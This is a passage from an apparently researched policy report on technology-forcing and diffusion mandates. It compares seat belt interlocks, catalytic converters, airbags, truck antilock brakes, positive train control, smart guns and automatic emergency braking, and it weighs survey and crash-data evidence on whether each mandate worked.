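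But the effect faded during 1974, as the share of people in the front seats of 1974 models who wore both belts fell from 64% in February to 41% in November. A later survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found 29.2% belt use in 1974 models. Mechanical faults caused some of the decline. About one driver in five told Westefeld and Phillips that the interlock had malfunctioned, most often by refusing to start the car even with the belt fastened, and about half of those drivers had not had it fixed. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable, and overall 59% had an unfavorable impression of the system.

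People complained to Congress in large numbers about the seat belt interlock. Jerry Mashaw, the legal scholar who studied NHTSA's history, has said that Congress got more letters about it than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre". In October 1974, about 14 months after the requirement began, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), the law also stopped the agency from accepting an interlock as a way to meet its standards and from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

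The backlash led NHTSA to replace the interlock with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When the agency later tested the new reminder on rental cars in Phoenix, belt use was 13.1% with it and 12.8% with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board notes that this standard was still in effect nearly 30 years later, although by then Ford had voluntarily added a chime that repeated for up to five minutes.

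Congress let NHTSA accept seat belt interlocks as a compliance option in 2012, but still doesn't allow it to require them. When BMW asked to use one in place of a crash test with unbelted dummies, the agency refused, partly because it couldn't tell whether drivers would accept it. Milder versions may do better. In a 2009 study of commercial drivers, a device that delayed shifting into gear for up to eight seconds raised belt use by 20 percentage points. General Motors later offered a 30-second version on certain 2015 models, but only to fleets, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Drunk-driver detection may meet similar resistance because it would also stop some people from driving their own cars.

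### Speed and attention warnings in Europe

The European Union has let drivers switch off its newer warnings. Its rules require intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either alerts a driver who exceeds it or makes the car resist going faster. They also require a warning for drowsy or inattentive drivers. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, reports that all new cars must now also have a system that detects distraction directly, generally with a camera or sensor aimed at the driver.

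The British consumer group Which? explains that speed assistance and the drowsiness warning must come back on whenever the car starts, so a driver can't turn either off for good. The 1974 seat belt interlock, by contrast, stayed disabled once someone had unplugged it.

Survey estimates of how many people switch these systems off vary widely. A Which? survey of more than 1,500 British drivers found that 54% turned off at least one of five main driver aids. IAM RoadSmart (2025), a road safety charity, reported that 46% turned off speed assistance, and drivers complained of constant beeping, vibrating steering wheels and wrong speed limits. Most new cars sold in Britain have speed assistance even though British law didn't require it.

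A second British survey produced much lower figures. Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle* reports that, of 2,016 drivers the charity surveyed in March 2025, 10.9% had switched off speed assistance and 7.4% the drowsiness warning. The speed assistance figure may be lower because many British cars are too old to have the system. If about a quarter of Brake's respondents had it, 10.9% of all respondents would be roughly 44% of those who could turn it off, close to the 46% in the first survey.

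Professional drivers also switch off safety systems. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 59% said they did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five said they switched them off frequently (ETSC, *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, 2026). All these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much of the time the systems are off. That matters because someone who silences the speed warning on one familiar road loses much less protection than someone who does it on every trip.

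Some drivers probably switch the systems off because of errors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, argues that official tests measure accuracy over the distance traveled, whereas drivers notice mistakes where the speed limit changes (Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* describes its research). Suppose a 20-mile trip has ten changes of speed limit, and the system shows the old limit for a tenth of a mile after each one. The system would be right for 95% of the distance, so the car could do well on the official measure and still annoy its driver ten times.

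American drivers seem fairly open to anti-speeding technology, at least before they have lived with it. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 64% of people asked about a version that only gives warnings found it acceptable, compared with about half for versions that make the accelerator harder to press or restrict acceleration (IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows*). The rental-car trial of the 1970s suggests also asking whether people would disconnect the device in their own car.

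### The V-chip

The V-chip did nothing until parents set it up, so they had no need to disable it. Congress required this content filter in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and by January 2000 all new American televisions with screens of 13 inches or more had to include it. The chip reads each program's rating and blocks anything above the level a parent has chosen. The technology arrived on time and worked, at least for parents who trusted the ratings, which the television industry assigned itself.

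Few parents used it. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's surveys, 7% of all parents had used the V-chip in 2001 and 15% in 2004. The 2004 survey, *Parents, Media and Public Policy*, also shows why the figure was so low:

| Parents in 2004 | Share |
|---|---|
| Had used the V-chip | 15% |
| Knew they had one but had not used it | 20% |
| Had bought a new television since January 2000 but didn't think it had one | 39% |
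| Had not bought a new television since January 2000 | 26% |

More than half of the parents with a new television didn't think it had the filter. Among those who knew they had one, 43% had used it. Not knowing about the filter was therefore a bigger obstacle than disliking it, and a publicity campaign might have helped more than a better filter. Some of the parents who left it off may not have needed it, because they watched with their children or had other rules about television.

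## Laws that required technology not yet on sale

Most new cars had catalytic converters within five years of the 1970 limits on exhaust pollution, but airbags did not become compulsory until nearly twenty years after the 1969 airbag proposal. The histories mostly support Gerard and Lave's view that politics and regulatory procedure caused the different outcomes, but at least three other differences between the cases may also have mattered.

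### The 90% cut in exhaust pollution

Congress amended the Clean Air Act on December 31, 1970. The amendments required emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide from 1975 models to be at least 90% below the limits for 1970 models, and nitrogen oxides to fall by 90% a year later. Johnson (2016) explains in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that the limits were a performance standard. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy", according to Lee and colleagues.

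Catalytic converters, which use a metal coating to turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, already existed for other machinery when the law was passed. Even so, people often describe the law as an order to invent something from nothing. John German, a former EPA official, told Hagerty that the government had mandated technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time". *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes an earlier dispute over converters in California. In March 1964, carmakers told the state that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June, the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them converters from teams of outside suppliers. In August, the carmakers announced that they could be ready for the 1966 model year with their own equipment.

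In 1970, nobody had a converter that could meet the new limits for the 50,000 miles the law required. Congress let a carmaker ask the EPA for a single one-year suspension if it had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available.

In the spring of 1972, five manufacturers asked the EPA to suspend the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Carmakers and suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, and only one had met both limits, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). None had completed 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available, although it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits in time under certain conditions. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, adjusted the test results for differences in fuel, for wear and for the gap between prototypes and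 production cars. He decided that the companies hadn't proved the technology unavailable, and refused the suspension.

The suppliers were more optimistic than the carmakers. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, announced later in 1972 that one of its converters had lasted the full 50,000 miles. Ford, which had contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters from Engelhard, objected that the test had used unusually clean fuel and oil and the wrong driving cycle. Chrysler dropped Engelhard for a competitor. Engelhard officials called this a punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler said its reasons were economic, but other suppliers could still see the risk of contradicting a customer.

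In February 1973, the D.C. Circuit ordered Ruckelshaus to reconsider. The judges rejected the carmakers' argument that only existing technology counted as available, but they wanted firmer grounds for predicting what would become available. They also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April but set interim limits for it. A General Motors vice president had warned Congress that installing converters on every 1975 model could conceivably stop production entirely, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. In the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), Ruckelshaus agreed that introducing converters on all cars at once risked shortages and defects. He therefore set limits strict enough to require converters on all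 new passenger cars in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's cars, and looser limits elsewhere. The looser limits were still 83% below the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions of a car with no controls.

By then the carmakers disagreed. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors, which had spent an estimated $215 million on converters, testified that the converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. The EPA had also certified a Honda engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Congress kept the interim limits. Dexter reports that General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%. The EPA also required unleaded gasoline for these cars because lead ruins the catalyst, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes.

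Nitrogen oxides were harder to control, because the hot, complete combustion that reduces the other two pollutants produces more nitrogen oxides. A "three-way" converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. Keeping that ratio requires an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. In early 1975, a General Motors vice president called the system "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California officials announced that Volvos with a three-way converter, using an Engelhard catalyst and a Bosch sensor, had averaged 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the original limit. Congress was then debating whether to weaken the nitrogen oxide limit, and in 1977 it did. Even so, General Motors soon planned to use three-way converters on all its 1981 cars.

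The table shows when each original limit finally took effect:

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Year the limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 or 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Lee and colleagues give 1981 for carbon monoxide, while Dexter gives 1982. The 1977 law set the nitrogen oxide limit at 1.0 gram, and a further 60% cut in 1994 brought it to about the original figure.

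The best-known success among technology-forcing laws missed its deadline for every pollutant. Even so, cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026), which attributes most of the improvement to the catalytic converter.

### Twenty years of airbag deadlines

NHTSA first proposed requiring airbags in July 1969. By the time the Supreme Court considered the rule in 1983, the agency had issued about 60 notices on it. These were the main changes:

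| Decision | When cars would need passive protection in front |
|---|---|
| July 1969 (proposal) | January 1972 |
| 1970 (proposal) | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | July 1973 |
| March 1971 | August 1973 |
| February 1972 | August 1975 |
| 1975 | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Suspended indefinitely |
| 1977 | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| April 1981 | One-year delay for large cars |
| Later in 1981 | Canceled |
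| 1984 | Phased in from September 1986, all cars by model year 1990 |

The carmakers argued in court that airbags weren't ready for every car. But General Motors had announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection. The supplier Irvin Industries said in 1971 that its system met every published federal specification. According to the Sixth Circuit, another supplier, Eaton, expected to solve the danger to a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future", but the danger remained in the 1990s, when airbags killed children.

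In 1972 the Sixth Circuit upheld NHTSA's power to require technology not yet on sale but rejected its crash-test dummy. Fixing the dummy then became the agency's main task, as NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson. The EPA had no comparable problem because it measured grams of pollutant from a tailpipe.

General Motors tried to sell airbags. It installed them in 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from Eaton and offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976. It sold about 10,000 cars with them, a number Lee and colleagues call remarkably low, since cars with airbags didn't need the hated seat belt interlock. General Motors then joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

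In June 1976, the U.S. Department of Transportation (1976) scheduled a new hearing and proposed another year's delay. That December, Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the demonstration within months and reinstated the requirement. In 1981, the next administration canceled the requirement.

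NHTSA canceled the 1977 rule because of the equipment carmakers chose to meet it. The rule let them use either airbags or automatic belts, which wrap around a person as the door closes. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned automatic belts for about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and hardly increase belt use.

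The Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have disallowed them and required airbags, but it hadn't discussed doing so. The Court told the agency to reconsider but did not order it to require airbags. Carmakers had meanwhile stopped preparing because of the cancellation, and NHTSA reported in October 1982 that they couldn't comply before September 1985, three years after the canceled deadline.

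Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 1984, with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws by 1989, but not enough did. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and in 1991 Congress replaced the choice of passive restraints with an airbag requirement.

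### Testing Gerard and Lave's explanation

According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave argue that the EPA's threat was more credible than NHTSA's. Congress had written the pollution deadline into law and allowed the EPA to suspend it only briefly. NHTSA had set its own deadline and could postpone it whenever it liked, so carmakers had more to gain by lobbying.

*Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) lists carmakers' belief that they could defeat the regulation as one of the barriers to airbags. The carmakers had good reason to believe this, since the deadline moved nearly every time they objected.

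But the pollution deadlines also moved repeatedly. The EPA granted extensions in 1973 and 1975, and Congress pushed back the limits in 1974 and 1977. The more important difference between the pollution and airbag rules may be what carmakers had to do during the delays. When the EPA gave carmakers more time, it set interim limits that still required many of them to install converters, so they had to build most of the technology anyway. When NHTSA postponed airbags, carmakers could keep selling cars with ordinary belts, except during the brief period of the interlock.

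Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treated the technology as a "black box". General Motors could build a few thousand airbag cars in 1974, but that didn't prove that airbags were as ready as converters. Many parts had to work together, and carmakers and suppliers had to develop them jointly. The later deaths of children from airbags support this objection. An airbag that works poorly can kill someone, which is a more serious failure than the extra pollution from a poor converter.

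Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Both kinds increased in the 1970s, declined in the 1980s and increased again in the 1990s. Safety patents didn't lag in the 1970s, which suggests that something other than engineers giving up kept airbags from arriving. The patent counts support Gerard and Lave, since they suggest that the two rules prompted similar amounts of research but had very different effects on what companies sold.

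The regressions are harder to interpret. Rising compliance costs predicted more patents for safety equipment, including airbags, but not for emission controls. Taken literally, that would mean regulation spurred invention for the airbag mandate, which went badly, but not for the emissions mandate, which went well. Lee and colleagues think the quiet 1980s hid the effect on emissions, citing higher patenting in the years around each new pollution law. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from patent counts why converters reached the market first.

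At least three other differences between airbags and converters could have mattered. Opponents of airbags could recommend seat belts as a cheap alternative, while converters had no equally simple rival. Most buyers declined the optional airbags, but most buyers of 1975 cars got a converter whether they wanted one or not. General Motors, the largest carmaker, also had a commercial reason to want converters once it had paid to develop them, whereas hardly anybody bought the airbags it had invested in early.

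Two cases are too few to separate all these causes. Gerard and Lave are probably right that government procedure mattered more than engineering, because officials found airbags feasible in 1976 and suspended the rule anyway. But the engineering was harder than it looked at the time, and a stricter NHTSA might have put dangerous airbags into millions of cars fifteen years earlier.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) adds that buyers helped decide the outcome. The 1984 rule still allowed automatic belts, but airbags won because customers thought them safer. Albaum was an executive at an insurer that campaigned for airbags, so had little reason to understate what regulation had achieved.

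### Two devices that came too soon

NHTSA did hold firm on Standard 121, a rule for truck brakes that took effect in early 1975. As NHTSA explained to Congressman John Anderson, new trucks and trailers with air brakes had to stop from up to 60 miles per hour, on wet or dry roads, loaded or empty, without leaving a 12-foot lane. Their wheels could not lock above 10 miles per hour. This was meant to prevent jackknifing, in which a trailer swings around toward the cab. In practice, manufacturers needed antilock brakes to comply.

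The equipment came roughly on schedule, after some delays, but it was unreliable. According to NHTSA, Senator Roman Hruska forwarded a complaint in February 1975 that the new brakes might be less safe than the old ones. A recall notice from April 1978, *Paccar Incorporated*, covered 4,969 vehicles with the wrong part in an electronic brake controller. If another component failed, an axle would lose its brakes and the warning light would not come on.

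Six days after Paccar reported that defect, the Ninth Circuit decided *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). The court held that the antilock requirement had been neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect, and told NHTSA to gather convincing evidence of reliability before imposing it again. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Levin, 1978) explained that the ruling invalidated only parts of the road tests for trucks and trailers, so most of the standard survived.

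NHTSA tried again after better electronics and long European experience had made antilock brakes dependable. It required them on new truck tractors from March 1997 and on trailers and other heavy trucks a year later. This time the brakes worked and stayed in use. NHTSA later estimated that they reduced tractor-trailer crashes by about 3%, with no statistically significant effect on fatal crashes. The 22-year delay therefore led to fewer deaths than the original hopes for the standard implied.

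The rule requiring emergency locator transmitters had a similar start, but nobody struck it down. These radio beacons are meant to switch on automatically when an airplane crashes. A law of December 1970 required them on most newly built small airplanes after one year and on existing ones after three. Manufacturers met the demand quickly with cheap units that used a simple impact switch.

The rule put a transmitter in nearly every small airplane, but by later official estimates, the first generation worked in only about a quarter of crashes, and about 97% of the alerts that rescuers received were false. Hard landings and rough handling set off the transmitters, so rescuers had good reason to doubt any signal. At those rates, 100 alerts would include three real crashes, while another nine airplanes would have crashed without sending a signal.

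Starting in 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration required new installations to use a better beacon design, which NASA researchers expected to work in about 73% of crashes. Newer digital beacons do somewhat better and transmit a code that identifies the airplane, so rescuers can phone the owner before sending a search party. Satellites stopped monitoring the old signal in 2009, but the agency didn't require owners of small airplanes to replace their old beacons.

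### Trains that brake themselves

Positive train control automatically stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. Amtrak and a few freight railroads had versions of it in 2008, but no system worked across the whole network, where one company's locomotives constantly run on another's track. That September, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress required railroads to install the technology by December 31, 2015, on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous chemicals.

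The railroads had to equip about 20,000 locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. As the deadline approached, most were far from ready. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the chemicals on January 1 rather than break the law. In October 2015, Congress gave them three more years, with up to two beyond that for railroads that had installed their equipment and met other conditions.

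This is close to what Kleit's model of enforcement predicts, in which companies miss a target by so much that the government has to grant relief. But the railroads met the second deadline. In December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. The conditions for extra time may have helped, because a railroad couldn't get the last two years just by being late.

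In May 2015, while positive train control was still delayed, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that the technology would have prevented the derailment.

Positive train control was always likely to cost far more than its safety benefits were worth. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, or about 20 times its estimated safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. The National Transportation Safety Board has counted 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, with about 300 deaths, or roughly six a year. With so few deaths a year, the period since 2020 is too short to show how well the system works. If it does save about six lives a year, its safety benefits will be roughly what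 the government predicted, and well below its cost.

### Smart guns and cellulosic fuel

New Jersey's 2002 law on "personalized" handguns, which only an authorized user can fire, tied its deadline to when the guns went on sale, to avoid requiring a product that dealers could not get. Three years after the state's attorney general found that such a gun was on sale anywhere in the United States, dealers in New Jersey would be allowed to sell almost no other kind of handgun.

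A trigger like this meant that nobody had to comply until the technology existed, but it also gave opponents of gun control a strong reason to keep the first smart gun off the market. In 2014, shops in California and Maryland prepared to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that fired only when it was near a special watch. Both backed out after furious protests, and the Maryland dealer received death threats. The attorney general then decided that the iP1 didn't meet the law's definition, so selling it would not have triggered the mandate. In 2017, a hacker showed that cheap magnets could defeat its lock.

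In 2019, New Jersey replaced the ban on ordinary handguns with a requirement that dealers stock at least one smart gun once a state commission approved a model. The ban never took effect. It may well have delayed the technology it was meant to encourage, although smart guns also had technical problems and few obvious buyers.

The US quota for cellulosic biofuel is an unusually clear example of a target that the technology never reached, although it isn't a safety rule. Cellulosic fuel comes from stalks, wood and other inedible plant matter. In 2007, when no company was producing it commercially, Congress ordered fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022.

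No qualifying fuel was produced in 2010 or 2011. The law let the EPA lower each year's quota to the amount it expected producers to make, and the agency did so every year. In 2013, a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 quota because the EPA had deliberately favored a high forecast to encourage the industry. The judges pointed out that the refiners who had to pay for any shortfall were not the companies trying to make the fuel. The penalty therefore fell on businesses that could do little to increase production.

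By 2022, the EPA had set the quota at 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original target. Producers were making hardly any of the liquid fuel that Congress had in mind. Nearly all of the 630 million gallons was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the agency had begun counting as cellulosic in 2014.

### What separated the successes

On the four tests, the cases compare as follows:

| Technology | On time? | Functioned? | In use? | Reduced harm as predicted? |
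|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converters | Device yes, full limits 5 to 18 years late | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late |
| Airbags | No, nearly 20 years late | Yes, but early designs killed some children | Yes | No, much less |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1975 | Roughly | Not reliably | Until the 1978 ruling | No |
| Locator transmitters | Roughly | In about a quarter of crashes | Yes | Probably not |
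| Positive train control | No, five years late | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Smart guns | No | No approved model under the 2002 law | No | No |
| Cellulosic biofuel | No | Only on a small scale | Barely | Not a safety rule |

The two devices that arrived closest to on time also worked worst. Truck manufacturers and beacon makers met their deadlines with equipment that hadn't been proven in ordinary service. Converters were introduced more gradually, because the 1973 suspension gave carmakers a year in which to equip California's cars and only some of the rest, so any defects would have affected fewer people. A device can meet its deadline and still work poorly, and an agency that counts only installations won't detect the problem.

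Mandates also did better when companies could comply in stages. An agency can set a limit of 1.5 grams and tighten it later, and a railroad can equip one line at a time. This lets the government make concessions without letting companies stop work. An airbag can't be installed in stages, but NHTSA could have required airbags in a tenth of new cars first, as Ruckelshaus did with converters and as the agency eventually did in 1986.

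Outside suppliers helped, but unlike the supplier in the two-carmaker example, they didn't guarantee enforcement. Engelhard's converters undermined the claim that the 1975 limits were impossible. Eaton and Irvin had airbags at about the same time, but NHTSA still postponed its rule for more than a decade. A supplier can show that compliance is possible, but the government must also be willing to enforce the law. Where no supplier had a good product, as with cellulosic fuel, enforcement would have achieved little beyond fines.

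Influential supporters also mattered. General Motors defended converters because it had already paid for them. Nobody in the gun business had a comparable stake in smart guns, and New Jersey's law gave gun owners across the country a reason to oppose them.

These seven cases can suggest what helps a mandate succeed, but they can't show how often mandates succeed, because they aren't a random sample. This report includes them because each has a requirement with a specific date and a well-documented outcome, and because they range from a clear success to a clear failure. Converters and airbags are famous because large companies fought over them for years, which left records of court rulings and congressional hearings. A rule that companies met quietly leaves few such records, and so does a proposal that an agency dropped before it became law. Counting only the famous cases could therefore make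 technology-forcing look better or worse than it is.

Hindsight also distorts the record. People tend to assume that a device now in common use was nearly ready when the law passed, and that a device that failed never had a chance. In 1972, however, one car in 500 met the pollution limits, and several companies said their airbags were almost ready.

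## Required and voluntary adoption compared

Automatic emergency braking reached nearly every new American car before any law required it. The system detects a likely collision, warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Carmakers installed it under a voluntary pledge that they could meet with very little braking. A federal standard requires much more, but it has not yet taken effect and may be delayed.

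### The 2016 pledge

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and NHTSA negotiated the pledge with 20 carmakers. Each promised to put automatic braking in at least 95% of its vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 pounds or less by 2023, and 10,000 pounds or less by 2026.

All 20 automakers met the 2023 goal. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have also met the 2026 goal. Only five of them sell vehicles in the heavier class, such as the Ford F-250 pickup. Stellantis, the last to finish, put automatic braking on every heavier vehicle it built between September 2025 and August 2026. The pledge set no separate target for this class, so a company could have kept its promise while leaving the system off many of its heavier pickups.

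A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph could therefore count toward the 95%.

NHTSA predicted in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic braking standard equipment three years sooner than regulation could. The gap turned out to be at least six years, because the federal mandate's first deadline was 2029. But the pledge may have delayed the mandate. Consumer advocates petitioned for one in January 2016, two months before the carmakers signed the pledge, and NHTSA refused a year later, partly because of the pledge.

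### The federal standard

Congress ordered an automatic emergency braking standard in its 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA proposed one in June 2023 and issued it as FMVSS 127 in May 2024, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

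That is far harder than what the pledge required. With hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 17 feet to slow from 25 to 15 mph, but about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. At the higher speed, the system must start braking nearly two seconds before the car would hit the obstacle, when the driver might still steer around it. Braking later risks hitting the car ahead, but a system that brakes too readily produces false positives, stopping hard when there is no danger and risking a crash from behind.

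FMVSS 127 is therefore a diffusion mandate for the device and, at least in part, a technology-forcing mandate for its performance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade group, called the 62 mph requirement practically impossible with available technology and sued in January 2025. In response to petitions against the rule, NHTSA had already clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect, or in what form.

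On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false positives and the risks of unexpected braking.

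Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars already had some form of the technology. The group found the decision especially confusing because the government was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The Tire Industry Association supports the delay and wants to know how the rule applies to shops that fit custom tires and wheels, according to *TIA Seeks AEB Answers on Custom Tire Fitments* (Welch, 2026).

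Neither side's evidence settles whether carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline. The 90% figure includes systems that barely satisfy the pledge. NHTSA tested cars built about four years before the deadline, so some shortfall was to be expected. Carmakers also had reason to hope for a delay once they sued and the government froze the rule, so, as in Yao's model, slow progress doesn't prove the problem is hard.

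When the EPA postponed the 1975 pollution limits, it set interim limits that kept carmakers working to reduce emissions. NHTSA mentioned no interim standard for braking in its announcement. An interim standard for lower speeds, where current systems perform better, could have preserved some of the progress made since 2016.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The best American evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

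The researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Automatic braking should reduce only the first kind of crash, so the second kind indicates how much people drove and in what traffic.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without automatic braking | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

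The raw ratio is 58% lower with automatic braking, partly because equipped cars are newer and have different drivers. After adjusting for such factors, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a follow-up using the same vehicles, found an increase from 44% to 53%. It also found that automatic braking prevented 55% of rear-end crashes with moderate or more serious injuries. The pledge's minimum never rose and the federal standard covered none of these cars, so carmakers improved their systems for other reasons.

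Results for pedestrians and cyclists were much weaker. PARTS estimated a 9% reduction in crashes that injured them, with a range of 3 to 14%. The insurers' institute had estimated 27% for pedestrian crashes. With 21% of vehicles equipped, as in 2023, the PARTS figure implies a national reduction of about 2%, compared with about 6% for the institute's figure. The studies used different methods and counted different crashes, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the PARTS result supports NHTSA's decision to require better pedestrian detection, particularly at night, when most American pedestrian deaths occur.

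Automatic braking also prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, on wet roads and on curves. It was less effective in full-size pickups, and its benefit fell by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. According to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*, an earlier study by the insurers' institute found that automatic braking cut pickups' rear-end crash rates by 43%, but that pickups were less likely to have it. The pledge gave automakers three extra years to add it to the heaviest pickups, even though those can do the most damage to whatever they hit.

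These estimates count every car built with the system, whether or not the driver had switched it off. They therefore measure effectiveness rather than efficacy, and effectiveness is what matters for judging a mandate. Carmakers supplied the data and helped direct the research, but the nonprofit MITRE ran the analysis, and its main result agrees with earlier studies.

Carmakers have also voluntarily added features that do little. Cars that only warned drivers when they drifted out of a lane had no significant reduction in crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road, while those that also steered back into the lane had 4 to 5% fewer.

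### What the stability control rule added

The stability control rule, unlike FMVSS 127, is old enough to assess. NHTSA proposed it in September 2006 and issued it in April 2007. It applied to 55% of each carmaker's vehicles in the 2009 model year, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and all of them in 2012.

According to Kahane's figures for each model year, stability control appeared in a few 1998 cars and spread slowly. About 12.5% of new cars had it in both 2004 and 2005. Light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans, started later but had reached 17% by 2005.

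To estimate what the rule added, one has to guess how the system would have spread without it. New equipment often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of equipped to unequipped vehicles grows by the same factor each year. Between 2005 and 2008, that factor was about 1.44 for cars and 2 for light trucks. In 2008, for example, 62% of light trucks had the system and 38% didn't, a ratio of 1.63. Doubling the ratio gives 3.27 for 2009, or 77% of light trucks. Continuing both trends gives:

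| Model year | Cars, actual | Cars, projected | Light trucks, actual | Light trucks, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20% | | 31% | |
| 2007 | 20% | | 49% | |
| 2008 | 30% | | 62% | |
| 2009 | 36% | 38% | 82% | 77% |
| 2010 | 75% | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| 2011 | 89% | 56% | 94% | 93% |
| 2012 | 100% | 65% | 100% | 96% |

On this projection, the rule added almost nothing for light trucks but a great deal for cars. It put stability control in an extra 28% of 2010 cars, 32% of 2011 cars and 35% of 2012 cars, or about 5.7 million cars in total if six million were sold each year. Without the rule, stability control would not have reached 95% of new cars until the 2019 model year, seven years later than it did.

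The projected shares for cars and light trucks in 2011 average about 75%, which is similar to NHTSA's own forecast. When the agency wrote the rule, it used carmakers' production plans to estimate that 71% of 2011 vehicles would have stability control even without the requirement.

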